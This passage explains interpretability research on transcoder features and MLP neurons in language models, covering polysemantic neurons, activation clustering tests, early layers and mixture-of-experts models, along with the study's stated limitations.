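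On the input side, the features pick out the cases in which neuron 5039 fires on "red" from those in which it fires on "transparent" or "display". On the output side, they show which other neurons write alongside it in those cases, which the neuron's own out vector does not show. Transcoders do not always find such features. Google's public transcoder for the same model had three relevant features, but each copied one of the three neurons, and the copy of neuron 5039 mixed "red" with "transparent" as the neuron does. The researchers describe the example as preliminary evidence of polysemanticity that transcoders can resolve.

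They then looked for similar structure in 50 random neurons from the same layer. For each neuron, they used a standard method to sort up to 4,096 of its strongest activations into 16 clusters, based on which other neurons were active at the same time. They gave a language model passages from two of a neuron's clusters and asked it which cluster a new passage came from. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder than ROTATE's completeness test, in which the wrong answers came from other neurons.

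A second version tested whether a few other neurons are enough to identify a cluster. It replaced the clusters' own passages with text that strongly activated the four neurons closest to each cluster. The language model's accuracy fell to 76%, still well above chance. Accuracy was between 60% and 73% for clusters based on transcoder features, and the two training methods designed to tie features to neurons did worse than ordinary training.

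The clusters support the idea that a neuron's strong activations fall into distinct groups, each with its own companion neurons. Simple clustering identified these companions at least as well as transcoders did, so the clusters do not show that transcoders are the best way to find the groups. The 93% score may also be high partly because clustering passages by the activity of thousands of other neurons tends to separate them by topic, whatever the original neuron is doing.

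### Early layers and mixture-of-experts models

Neuron features are less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half by the middle layers. Among the features found to influence particular predictions, neuron features made up at most a third in the first third of the layers, and a smaller share of the most influential ones. One possible reason is that early neurons are more polysemantic, as Gurnee and colleagues' probes had suggested. The share in these layers also depends on the starting values and other details of training.

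All 13 transcoders are for dense models, which use every neuron in a layer on every token. Many recent open models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. These models have far more neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has room for almost exactly two features per neuron, one for each sign. If it copied every neuron perfectly, it would have nothing else to learn.

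The transcoder matched only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44% when it started from neuron directions. A smaller experiment suggests that training is part of the difficulty. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP of the same size recovered 72.6% of the original neurons, while one an eighth of the size recovered only 0.9% but still explained about 85% of the variance in the layer's output. A network can therefore reproduce a layer quite accurately with almost none of the same units, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that a transcoder's features exist in the model.

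The researchers advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models. The neurons of these models may also be more specific than those of dense models. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron for a two-word phrase responded most strongly to text containing that phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in dense models. These early results come from a few layers and models. The study as a whole used mostly base models and mostly English text, and it included no systematic human ratings.
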